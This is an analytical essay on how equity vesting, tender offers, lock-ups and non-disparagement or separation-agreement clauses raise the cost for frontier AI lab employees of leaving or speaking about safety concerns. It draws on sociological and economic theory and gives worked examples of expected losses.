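# Exit costs, non-disparagement and dissent inside frontier AI labs

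## Greedy institutions, exit costs and voice

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff usually see the dangers of a new model before anyone outside does, and outsiders can mistake their silence for agreement. An engineer who says nothing may think the work is safe, or may think it is dangerous but have too much to lose. A board or regulator can't tell these cases apart without finding out what the engineer would have lost by speaking up or leaving.

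Sociologists studied this problem in monasteries, royal courts and communes, and economists studied it in firms that sold bad products. They developed most of the ideas needed to assess a lab, though the evidence for those ideas is patchier than one would expect given how famous they are.

### Loyalty without walls

In 1974 the American sociologist Lewis Coser published a book on what he called greedy institutions, organisations that seek a member's undivided loyalty and get it through voluntary commitment, without physical confinement. They are greedy in that they override the usual limits on what one group can claim from a person. Most people in modern societies belong to several circles, and each gets only a share of their time. Egger de Campo (2014), in *Neue Medien*, a German essay that applies Coser's ideas to internet companies, points out that modern societies protect this arrangement.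 Working-time laws limit what an employer may ask, and people can withdraw from one group to another, so that no single group watches them all day.

According to Egger de Campo, greedy institutions keep members without locking them in by offering something they badly want, such as the pure truth, a place among the chosen, or special access to power or wealth. They also press members to weaken or avoid outside ties that might compete. Priestly celibacy was one of Coser's examples, because a priest without a wife has no household whose interests could conflict with the Church's. Some American utopian communities of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries instead required promiscuity, which Coser argued had the same effect because it also kept members from pairing off.

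Coser's *The Alien as a Servant of Power* (1972) examines another case, the court Jews who served the princes of Baroque Germany, in which dependence mattered more than belief. Rulers who wanted more freedom to act against nobles and officials chose servants with no roots in the country. These servants depended totally on the ruler, could not build up any power of their own, and did not have to believe in anything. The closest equivalent at a modern company is probably an employee whose visa depends on the job.

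Coser's greedy institution is easy to confuse with an older idea, the total institution. *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, a selection that draws on the sociologist's 1961 book *Asylums*, defines a total institution as a place where many people in the same situation live and work together, cut off from the wider society, under formal administration. People ordinarily sleep, play and work in different places under different authorities, but in a prison or a mental hospital they do all three in one place under one authority, often behind locked doors, high walls or water. Goffman also counted monasteries as total institutions, so a monastery may be an institution of both kinds. The two kinds differ in what holds people there. Lab staff go home at night and can resign by email, which shows that a lab is not a total institution but doesn't show whether it is a greedy one.

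### What the communes can and cannot tell us

Coser picked his cases to illustrate an idea. Testing it requires organisations that vary in what they ask of members, as the American communes of the nineteenth century did. In her 1968 paper *Commitment and Social Organization*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter split commitment into three parts: staying in one's role (continuance), attachment to the other members (cohesion) and obedience to the group's norms (control). Two processes support each part. Members stay because of sacrifice and investment, grow attached to one another through renunciation and communion, and obey because of mortification and surrender. Her 1972 book has "transcendence" in place of surrender, according to the Talking About Organizations podcast page *Commitment and Community*. The right-hand column below is a guess at where to look for these processes in a company,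 and is not part of her study.

| Mechanism | What the member does | Possible counterpart at a company |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gives something up in order to belong | Turning down a safer career |
| Investment | Puts in resources that leavers lose | Years spent earning equity |
| Renunciation | Drops ties that compete with the group | Seeing less of outside friends |
| Communion | Shares work, ritual and fellowship | Retreats, shared housing |
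| Mortification | Opens the private self to the group's judgement | Self-criticism in front of colleagues |
| Transcendence | Submits to a higher purpose or authority | Belief that the company's success matters to humanity |

She then compared successful communes, which she defined as those that lasted at least 25 years, roughly a generation, with those that failed. Communes with stronger commitment mechanisms were more likely to last that long. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) lists the practices that mattered, among them income sharing, common worship and abstention from sex or alcohol. It also collects objections to the research, some of them serious. Counting mechanisms does not show how strong each one was, and a commune that practised celibacy for only part of its life was recorded as celibate. The sociologist John Hall reanalysed the same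 data in 1988 and found that a shared ethnic background or a shared belief in otherworldly powers could also lead to commitment, and these have little to do with how a commune is organised.

Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested a different theory in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*. A commune depends on everyone's labour, so it attracts people who want to live off the work of others. Fewer people will give up alcohol or hand over their possessions than will profess devotion, so demanding rules should screen out the uncommitted. Sosis and Bressler compared the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on members with how long the communes survived. Rubin and colleagues report that the requirements associated with the longest survival were those that were "costly to fake": uniform clothing, no alcohol, limited contact with outsiders and surrender of property.

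Both theories link high costs of membership to commitment, but they explain the link differently. The older theory holds that people value belonging more after giving up a lot to belong. The signalling theory holds that high costs deter less committed people, so those who remain were devoted from the start. The difference matters for a lab, since cancelling a restrictive contract will not produce many critics if staff are quiet because the lab hired believers.

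It is also unclear how far these findings apply to secular groups. Sosis later co-wrote a study of college fraternities. According to its abstract, reprinted by Nuwer, a journalist who tracks hazing deaths, differences in what the fraternities demanded of members did not explain differences in trust among them. The researchers suggested that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural belief. Even among communes, religion looks less important than it once did. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after controlling for other factors. Population, age and land ownership did matter. The land result at least suggests a role for exit costs, because land is an investment that members cannot easily take with them.

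Rubin and colleagues used 215 responses from their survey of living communities. They concluded that how a community makes decisions matters more to its success than any other factor. But they measured success by asking respondents to rate their community's decision-making process, so the result was partly built into the measure. That makes the finding less useful to anyone designing a complaints channel.

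The larger gap is that the studies linking commitment to communes' survival didn't measure whether members said what they thought. They give fair support to the claim that costly commitment keeps people from leaving, but almost none to the claim that it keeps them from speaking up.

### Exit, voice and silence

Economics helps explain why people stay quiet. Albert Hirschman's essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), which looks back on his 1970 book of the same name, distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he calls exit, or they can use voice, which in a lab means telling someone able to act, inside or outside, that something is wrong. A parent with a child at a failing school can move the child or go to the school board. Exit is usually easier, but it gives managers less information. They learn that someone left, and may not learn even that if a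 replacement arrives the next day.

His third term, loyalty, makes people reluctant to leave. Mike (2012), in *Hirschman Meets Williamson*, describes it as a tax on exit that is sometimes also a subsidy to voice, since some loyal people try to put things right and others suffer in silence. The paper traces much loyalty to investments that lose value outside the relationship, such as training that no other employer can use, friends at work, or a home bought near the office. People who have invested heavily in a job in these ways will behave like loyal people whether or not they feel any loyalty.

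Hirschman's original scheme failed to treat leaving and speaking as separate decisions, as the political theorist Brian Barry noted in 1974. A person can do both, or can stay and say nothing. The second possibility should worry anyone who relies on lab staff to raise the alarm.

Scholars disagree about whether a high cost of leaving suppresses voice or provokes it. One camp holds that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* sets out the best-known version of this view, a 2017 model by the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder. In the model, a government takes something from a citizen, who may leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if it needs the citizen to stay more than it minds the concession, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than by accepting the loss. Their example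 is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because everyone knew the money could move abroad. A star researcher with an offer from a rival lab is in much the same position. By this logic, an employee who cannot afford to leave has no leverage and may as well keep quiet.

Schoppa replies that the model leaves out how people come to act together. People who cannot escape a problem individually have more reason to organise than those who can, and because they stay, they know each other long enough to do it. A dictator who multiplies the price of water by five risks an uprising because nobody can stop drinking it. Rulers also learn from protest, so a ruler with some interest in the people's welfare may change course well before the protest becomes a threat. Together, the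 two mechanisms imply that organisations should respond when leaving is very easy and when it is nearly impossible. In the wide range between, it is sensible for people to stay silent, because leaving is too hard to threaten but not hard enough to make them organise.

Many lab employees probably sit in that middle stretch, since they could get another job but would give up a good deal to take it. However, Schoppa derived the curve by reasoning rather than measurement, and ends the paper by calling for experiments and observational studies to measure it. The curve also assumes that the cost of voice is modest and fixed, but an employer can raise it. And unlike the water-drinkers in the example, employees can be fired. Those with no good way out are also the most frightened of dismissal, so the upswing at the far end of the curve may be much weaker among employees than among citizens. It should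 be strongest where staff act in numbers too large to dismiss.

### A rule for when an employee speaks

These considerations fit into one inequality. An employee speaks if

**pB + M > qL + S**

On the left, p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and B is the value the employee puts on that change. M is the value of having done one's duty, regardless of the outcome. On the right, q is the chance of retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. L is the loss that retaliation would cause. S is the social harm, such as colleagues becoming unfriendly, which the employee suffers even if management behaves perfectly. The value of staying silent is set to zero.

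In an invented example, an employee values preventing a dangerous release at 100, sees a 5% chance that speaking up would prevent it, and values doing the right thing at 4. The left side is therefore 9. The employee also sees a 20% chance of retaliation, with a harm of 30, and expects a social harm of 5, so the right side is 11. The employee keeps quiet despite believing that the release is dangerous. A colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary, with B and M both at zero, also keeps quiet.

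The inequality also separates two costs that people tend to confuse. The cost of leaving is everything an employee loses by quitting, whether or not they criticise the employer. The cost of speaking is what they lose in addition, and only if they criticise or report the employer. Barry's point that the decisions are separate gives four cases.

| | Says nothing | Speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | No new loss | Social cost, and a chance of retaliation |
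| Leaves | Cost of leaving | Cost of leaving, plus the cost of speaking |

The cost of leaving enters the rule only through L, because the worst retaliation is usually dismissal, and a dismissed employee loses most of what a quitter loses. Suppose that this loss makes up 25 of the 30 in the example. If the employee resigns for an unrelated reason, such as moving to another city, the 25 is lost whether or not they speak. Retaliation can then take only the remaining 5, so the right side falls to 6 and the former employee speaks, provided that people still listen to someone who has left. But suppose the company may cancel vested equity (shares, options or profit units already earned) if a leaver criticises it, and this employee holds equity worth 40. The possible loss is now 45, the right side is 14, and the employee stays silent even after resigning. OpenAI's former departure terms affected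 this cost of speaking after leaving. A lab can have a very high cost of leaving and a low cost of speaking, or the reverse, and an assessor who adds them into one figure will recommend the wrong remedy.

Whether speaking up seems worthwhile also depends on how many people do it. If twenty people sign a letter, each is more likely to be heard and less likely to be singled out, and they may face less disapproval or even win approval. Each person's decision therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, so a staff can move from near-total silence to open revolt without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

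M needs a defence because it can look like a term added to make the sum come out. Hirschman at first treated voice as only a burden. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings of 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, most often where the public interest is at stake. On his account, customers stop buying a food that tastes bad but complain about one that is a health hazard. If he was right, the dangers of AI should prompt voice even when speaking up brings losses that nobody would accept over a dull product. He claimed this only for "some people at some time", though, and nobody can read M off a document. Barry complained that loyalty in the original theory was an "ad hoc equation-filler", able to explain any outcome after the fact. M and S are open to the same abuse. It is safer to begin with L, much of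 which can be worked out from a contract and a share price, and to use the other terms only where there is independent evidence for them.

The rule also wrongly treats a one-in-five chance of ruin as equal to a certain loss one-fifth as large, though most people with a mortgage would fear the chance of ruin more. Its terms are not independent either, because belief in a company's purpose can raise both the sense of duty and the social cost, and can lower B by persuading someone that the danger is under control.

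### Where the comparison with labs is weak

AI researchers depend far less on their employer than Shakers or Coser's court servants did. A Shaker who left the commune gave up a home and often property, whereas a researcher who leaves a lab can frequently start at a competitor the following month. Anthropic's own founders came from OpenAI. But this mobility does less for safety if the labs are all alike. Hirschman described customers who circulate among equally bad suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and never learns that anyone is unhappy. Labs could likewise fail to notice discontent among staff who move between them in search of a more careful one.

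Communes took their members' possessions, while labs make many of their staff rich. That wealth makes a person harder to frighten if it is already in the bank, but easier to frighten if the company still controls it. Two engineers with the same nominal fortune may therefore be in quite different positions, depending on how much of it they can spend.

The third difference, and the hardest to dismiss, is that current and former lab employees often criticise their employers in public, as recent resignations and dismissals show. A thoroughly greedy institution would see little such criticism. This evidence is not conclusive, because the visible critics are the people for whom the inequality favoured speaking, and their number does not show how many others stayed silent. Still, anyone who describes a lab as a sect needs to explain why so many of its members talk to journalists.

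The concept may also be too broad. Egger de Campo (2013), in *Contemporary Greedy Institutions*, extends it to management consultants, live-in carers for older people and social media users. Sullivan (2016), in *Work, Overwork, and the Work of Randy Hodson*, applies it to employers who use smartphones to stretch the working day. If Jesuits, consultants and Facebook users all qualify, a regulator learns very little from knowing that a lab does too, and would do better to use the concept as a guide to what to examine in the lab.

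### Four pressures, and what would count against each

The four places are money, contract, mission and social ties. A claim about any of them at a particular lab could turn out false, and an assessor should decide beforehand what would show that. Otherwise every fact will seem to confirm the suspicion, because the assessor can read silence as a sign of fear and criticism as a sign of how bad things have become.

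Money is the easiest factor to check. It mainly discourages people from leaving, but it also discourages them from speaking if the company can withhold or cancel a critic's financial benefits. Evidence against these effects would be that employees can sell most of their equity on a regular schedule, under terms that give managers no say over who takes part. Stronger evidence would be that known critics have sold on the same terms as everyone else. A high salary isn't evidence either way.

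Whether contracts pressure employees to stay quiet has to be judged from the signed documents, including any that people sign on the day they leave. A spokesperson's assurance that the company would never enforce a clause is weak evidence, because an employee deciding whether to speak has to consider what the company could do. If the agreements contain no promise of silence about safety and no power to take back earned equity, contracts are not a source of pressure to stay quiet. If a company releases former staff from such a promise in writing and they still have nothing critical to say, the promise was probably not what kept them quiet, and it becomes more likely that they actually agree with the company.

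The effect of mission is harder to assess, since belief in the company's purpose can lead a person to speak or to hold back. A survey showing that staff hold this belief would not show which effect it has. An assessor can look for a difference between what staff say under their names and what they say anonymously. If there is none, or if the most committed employees object most often and keep their standing afterwards, belief is not suppressing dissent at that lab. If devoted staff raise concerns only after they leave, belief may be suppressing it, but the other three pressures would produce the same pattern, so the assessor would have to rule them out first.

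Social ties are the least documented of the four. An assessor can ask earlier critics whether their friends at the lab kept seeing them, whether anyone else in the field hired them, and whether people still invite them to things. The assessor should also ask some people who left quietly, for comparison. If critics lost no more friends and waited no longer for their next job than quiet leavers did, the social penalty for speaking out is small, even if the lab's staff live and work closely together.

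## Working out what an employee would lose in money

Equity makes up most of what a lab employee stands to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee and equals about 46% of the company's revenue. That average is little help in working out one person's loss, which depends on how much equity they have earned and not yet sold, and on what the company can still do to it.

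### How the equity works

A grant is a promise of shares, or of something like shares, that the employee earns over several years on a vesting schedule. Many schedules run for four years and begin with a cliff, an initial period in which the employee earns nothing they can keep. With a one-year cliff, someone who leaves after eleven months gets no equity, and someone who stays a full year gets the first quarter of the grant at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

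Cliffs matter for dissent because they make dismissal very expensive for new employees. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and that December it reportedly told staff that it would drop the cliff altogether. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) cites, the aim was for new hires "to take risks without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. The company presumably meant ambitious research, not public criticism, but the change reduces how much money a new hire would lose if dismissed for either. xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

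An employee may hold a contractual claim on profits or a right to future shares, rather than shares themselves. OpenAI used to grant profit participation units, which gave the holder a claim on future profits without making them an ordinary shareholder. The holder has only the rights the contract grants, so an assessor can't assume the protections that come with common stock. Other companies grant restricted stock units, which turn into shares when the employee has served long enough. Some private companies add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, so an employee who leaves may hold units that have met the service condition but not the other one.

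Options are different again because the holder has to pay to use them. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day the option is granted. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported a trade involving early options in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure that senior insiders must file after trading. He reported buying 830,000 shares at $1.299 each on 27 November 2026 and selling them the same day for roughly $90 to $92 each, a gain of about $74 million before tax.

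Options often expire within three months of the holder leaving. If an employee leaves with 25,000 vested options at an exercise price of $10, and the shares are worth $50, they need $250,000 to exercise the options. They may also owe tax on a paper gain of $1 million, even though there may not yet be anyone willing or allowed to buy the shares. If they can't raise the money, they lose the $1 million gain. This loss can be severe, but it affects employees who leave quietly as well as those who criticize the lab.

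While a company is private, staff mostly turn equity into cash through tender offers, which are share sales that the company arranges. The company typically decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. A company with this discretion can punish a critic without cancelling any equity by excluding them from the sale. The critic then keeps shares that may be valuable on paper but can't easily be turned into cash.

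A listing lets staff sell shares on a public market instead of relying on that discretion, but they and investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. Sales may still be restricted after the lock-up ends. The law firm Cooley's model wording for a prospectus makes sales of such shares subject to federal resale rules and the company's own insider-trading policy, as well as the lock-up agreements.

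Under a donation matching scheme, the company adds to what staff give to charity from their equity. If an employee plans to give $500,000, the company matches it one for one, and the match ends on departure, then the charities lose $500,000 when the employee leaves, but the employee personally loses nothing. An assessor should record that figure separately from the employee's own losses. Some people who join a lab to give away what they earn will care about it more than about their own shares.

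### The two sums

With these pieces, both costs fit on two lines.

**Cost of leaving = U + E − R**

**Cost of speaking = V × (c + xd)**

U is the value of unvested equity, E is the value of options that the leaver can't afford to exercise before they expire, and R is whatever a new employer pays to make up for the loss. V is the value of vested equity that the employee hasn't sold. The company cancels this equity with probability c, or excludes the employee from sales with probability x, in which case the equity loses a fraction d of its value. Lost salary also belongs in the first line if the employee expects to earn less in the next job.

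A hypothetical employee has a grant of 40,000 units at $50 each, vesting evenly over four years. The grant is worth $2 million, the low end of the $2 million to $4 million range that Tim Tully, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, gave Fortune for research scientists at a startup in its fourth major funding round. The employee leaves after two and a half years, having earned 25,000 units worth $1.25 million, and loses the other 15,000, worth $750,000. If there are no options and no replacement grant, this $750,000 is the full cost of leaving.

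The cost of speaking depends on what the company can do with an employee's equity. If it can cancel vested equity when a leaver refuses to sign a promise not to criticise the company, as OpenAI's departure terms allowed between 2019 and 2024, refusing puts the whole $1.25 million at risk, on top of the $750,000. Suppose the company can only bar people from selling. If the employee sees a 20% chance of being barred, and being barred would reduce the equity's value by 40% through delay and risk, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × $1.25 million, or $100,000. If the shares trade freely and the company can't take them back, equity adds nothing to the cost of speaking.

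The same person with the same grant therefore faces a penalty of $1.25 million, $100,000 or zero, depending on a few lines in the contract. The other assumptions also matter, but most matter less.

| Change to the example | Cost of leaving | Cost of speaking if the company can cancel | Cost of speaking if it can only bar sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $750,000 | $1,250,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee has already sold half the vested units | $750,000 | $625,000 | $50,000 |
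| Unit price falls to $20 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Unit price rises to $100 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of exclusion is 50% | $750,000 | $1,250,000 | $250,000 |
| New employer replaces $500,000 of lost equity | $250,000 | $1,250,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee leaves after 3.5 years | $250,000 | $1,750,000 | $140,000 |

The last row is the most worrying. As a grant vests, an employee loses less money by leaving but, at a company that can cancel vested equity, risks losing more by speaking out. The longest-serving employees, who probably know the most, can therefore leave most easily but risk the most money if they explain why.

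The 20% is the least certain number in the example. The best evidence for it is the company's own record of how many known critics held equity at each tender and how many of them it left out. At most labs that will be only a few people, so the estimate should be a wide range. The assessor should also give the worst case, here a loss of $500,000, because the average understates how much people fear a large loss.

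An employee who speaks out and stays still holds the unvested $750,000 but would lose it if the company dismissed them. A 20% chance of dismissal would add $150,000 to the expected cost of speaking out.

Freely traded shares can still add to an employee's loss if a disclosure lowers the share price. If the price falls 5%, someone who still holds $1.25 million of stock loses $62,500, even if the company does nothing. Selling first would avoid the loss, but an employee who sells because of an undisclosed danger may be breaking insider-trading law.

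### Where each lab stands at the end of 2026

The company's discretion over share sales matters most at OpenAI, because its shares don't trade yet. *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese news report by Li from August 2026, describes a tender of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI had held two earlier tenders, of about $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion, and in June 2026 it confidentially filed for a listing without setting a date. The $7 billion tender was open to both current and former employees, so quitting did not by itself bar someone from selling. But only the eligibility rules and the list of sellers would show whether a former employee who had publicly attacked the company could sell on the same terms.

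Anthropic's position changed in November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering letting existing shareholders sell in the offering itself, with longer lock-ups than usual. It eventually staggered the sales. Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day after the prospectus, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Most of what staff owned stayed locked, because an amended filing from earlier that month had capped this first release at 10% of the group's locked securities, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported.

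Further blocks of between 303 million and 353 million shares, from a wider set of holders, will be released from lock-up on 15 December 2026 and on 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027. Another 1.7 billion will follow on the second full trading day after the annual results, and the rest in steps after each earnings report over the following year. MarketWatch put the total under lock-up at about 15.5 billion shares, including those from options, stock units and convertible notes. An employee can't work out from these totals how many shares they could sell, and would need to read their own agreement.

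The first release covered former employees as well as current ones, which matters for both costs. Someone who leaves has to wait, but so does everyone else. If the share price falls during the wait, critics lose the same amount per share as people who left quietly, so the delay isn't a cost of speaking. It would become one if the company could release some holders early and refuse others, so it is worth checking for a clause that allows this.

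Share prices can fall while employees wait. Pau pointed out in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. Someone with 10,000 unvested shares would have lost $1,115,000 by leaving at the first price and $883,000 at the second. Any assessment of a listed lab should therefore give the date of the share price it uses.

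The listing left two things alone. Unvested equity still goes when the employee does. And a market for the shares doesn't cancel any right that the company holds under the original grant, so if an agreement lets it take back vested equity, it can do so after the listing as well as before. Rao's sale is evidence that a serving executive could turn options into cash within days. A sale by an open critic would be better evidence. (The listing also brings Anthropic under additional securities law, which affects what the law protects.)

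Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to issue employees Class E stock, which lets them vote on certain limited matters. The stock carries no economic rights, so its value in this calculation is zero.

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are both publicly traded, so staff can generally sell vested shares on the market, except when company policy forbids trading. If they leave or are dismissed, what they lose is mostly unvested stock. Listed companies file their standard award agreements with the US securities regulator, the SEC, so a reviewer can start with those. Star researchers, whose silence would matter most, may have negotiated different terms.

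xAI is harder to place. SpaceX owns it, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, so an xAI grant from before the merger is worth whatever the merger terms turned it into. A reviewer needs the conversion terms, including whether vesting carried over and whether staff accepted any new conditions in exchange.

### Does money actually keep people quiet?

The arithmetic shows how much an employee would lose, but not whether people respond to the loss. The best evidence on that comes from industries very different from AI.

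Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied sharp increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job without changing the employer or its conduct. If fear of dismissal keeps workers silent, they should complain more after such an increase. Workers at individual facilities did file more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, according to Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), an earlier release of the paper. Retaliation was already more likely in those firms.

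This is fairly strong support for one part of the rule for speaking, that a smaller loss from retaliation makes employees more likely to speak up. The size of the effect can't carry over to a frontier lab, because unemployment insurance typically pays some hundreds of dollars a week, which matters a great deal to a warehouse worker and hardly at all to someone with $1.25 million in vested stock. The complaints also concerned hazards to the workers themselves and went to a regulator with the power to inspect and fine. A researcher worried about a future model is in less personal danger and has less access to a regulator with those powers. The direction of the effect does carry over, as does the hint that protection against loss has the most effect where employees have reason to distrust their managers.

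In the second study, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies that were misstating their accounts gave ordinary employees more stock options. Their sample covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 firms over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. From the start of the violation to its discovery, the misreporting firms granted rank-and-file options averaging 2.49% of shares outstanding, against 1.62% at comparison firms. They also granted more during this period than in other years, a difference that Fortune (2017) put at 14%.

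Among the misreporting firms, those that avoided a whistleblowing allegation had granted options averaging 2.44% of shares, 78% more than the 1.37% average at those that faced one. Call and colleagues concluded that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Firms didn't assign the options at random, and a fast-growing firm might both grant more of them and have fewer employees who understand its accounts. Sloan, in a published *Discussion of* the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. There is also a theoretical objection, which is that fraud eventually destroys value, so employees who own stock for the long run should want somebody to stop it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents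 both this argument and the opposing one, and cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. If that result holds up, being free to sell stock doesn't by itself make employees who own it more willing to report.

The misreporting firms are an imperfect comparison for labs. They inflated their results, which propped up the share price, so exposing them was almost certain to hurt anyone with options. A warning about a dangerous model might delay a product and reduce the lab's valuation, or might have no visible effect on either. Labs also have an obvious innocent reason for big grants, because rivals will otherwise hire their staff, so a reviewer shouldn't read generous equity as hush money. Still, the amounts per person are far larger at labs than at an ordinary company in 2005, so even a weak version of this effect could matter.

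### The case that rich staff can afford to speak

Money already in the bank has the opposite effect. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion between them by June 2026. OpenAI's $7 billion tender became public two months later. If the employee in the example sells half of the vested units, they have $625,000 before tax, enough to cover living costs of $150,000 a year for about four years. This money works like private unemployment insurance on terms no state offers, so if ordinary unemployment insurance leads to more complaints, it should too.

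This is a good argument, and it probably describes many early employees correctly. It is weaker for a staff as a whole, because the $14 billion total doesn't show who received the money. Fast-growing labs have many recent hires, who have little to sell. People who have sold may also still own equity worth several times what they sold, and new grants keep replacing the old ones. Someone with $2 million in cash and $10 million in equity that the company could cancel could still lose a lot of money by speaking, although it would no longer ruin them.

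Nor is equity the only thing at risk. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced up to 1,168 people who had sued their employers for defrauding the US government, using court records, a professional networking site and background checks. They looked separately at careers, finances and social lives, and an assessor of a lab should do the same. (Such whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered, which AI staff with a safety concern usually can't expect.)

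If having cash makes people freer to speak, named criticism should become more common after large tenders and lock-up releases, particularly from people who could sell. Anthropic's release dates are useful for testing this because the company fixed most of them before anyone knew what there would be to criticise. The test will be imperfect, since some people will also wait for those dates to resign. But if the locked shares are released over the next year and the number of open critics barely changes, money was probably not the main thing keeping people quiet.

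### What to ask for, and what goes wrong

A reviewer with access to the company can answer most of these questions by reading its documents for an afternoon. If the reviewer has no access, current or former employees can often supply their own copies, subject to the confidentiality terms they signed.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Equity plan and individual grant agreement | Any right to cancel, reduce or buy back vested equity, and the grounds for using it |
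| Departure agreement | Whether keeping vested equity depends on signing it |
| Option agreement | How long a leaver has to exercise, and at what price |
| Papers from the last few tender offers | Who could take part, how much each could sell, and who decided |
| Records of people left out of tenders | Whether they include known critics, and the reasons given |
| Lock-up agreement and insider-trading policy | Release dates, and whether the company can free some holders early |
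| Donation-matching rules | Whether the match ends on departure or depends on conduct |
| The employee's own equity statement | Units vested, unvested and sold, with dates |

The grant agreement may refer to a plan that the board can amend, so the reviewer needs the current version of the plan as well as the one in force when the employee joined.

The most common mistake is to count unvested equity as a penalty for speech. Headlines that a critic "gave up $2 million" by leaving usually describe what any employee in the same position would have given up. The opposite mistake is to ignore unvested equity for current employees, who would lose it if they were dismissed.

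Reviewers also tend to use the latest valuation without adjusting it. A private company's share price comes from a deal with a few investors, and an employee who can't sell at that price has less to lose than it suggests. Tax reduces the loss further. At a combined rate of 40%, an employee who would have sold $1.25 million of stock loses $750,000 after tax when the company cancels it.

If a company has never cancelled anyone's equity, that is a reason to set c low, but not to zero, because the threat can deter employees without being carried out. A company that does not intend to use the power to cancel equity loses nothing by deleting the clause.

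## Reading the contracts people sign when they join and leave

A lab can cancel a critic's equity only if its contracts allow it, and most employees read those contracts once, if at all. An employee may sign an employment contract and a confidentiality agreement on joining, a grant agreement with each award of equity, and perhaps a separation agreement on leaving. A reviewer should read them together, because a routine clause signed on joining can make a harsh term in the separation agreement enforceable.

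Under OpenAI's old paperwork, new staff agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over anything that happened in the job, so even a careful reader might have seen nothing odd. But the release OpenAI gave to leavers was a long contract in which they also promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise.

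### What each clause does

| Clause | What the employee agrees to | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Not to criticise the company | How long it lasts, and whether it covers true statements and public facts |
| Secrecy of the agreement | Not to reveal its terms | Whether it hides only the sum paid, or the existence of the other promises too |
| Non-interference | Not to disrupt the company's business relationships | Whether "interfere" has a definition and an end date |
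| General release | Not to sue over past events | Whether promises about future speech come with it |
| Liability for damages | To pay for losses from a breach | Whether there is a cap, such as the amount of severance paid |
| Arbitration | To settle disputes before a private arbitrator | Whether it covers claims of retaliation |
| Signing deadline | To decide by a set date | Whether there is time to find a lawyer |
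| Exception for regulators | Keeps the right to report to the authorities | Whether the employee can report without telling the company |
| Mutuality | Sometimes the company makes the same promise | Who is bound, and whether one side can end it alone |

Defamation law lets a company sue over damaging falsehoods. A non-disparagement clause can also cover true statements and opinions about publicly available facts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces OpenAI's wording. Departing employees agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee who later published an unflattering safety test of an OpenAI model would have had to guess whether it broke the agreement.

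If people who leave can't say what they signed, outsiders may take their silence for approval, and current staff don't find out what they will be asked to sign when they leave. This secrecy about the agreement is separate from the duty to protect the company's own information, which staff usually take on when they join.

According to the post, OpenAI's non-interference clause forbade almost anything that might reduce the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of these agreements, thought it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. His reading is the more natural one for this type of clause. But the clause protected relationships with investors, and a public warning could deter investors even if nobody was stealing those relationships.

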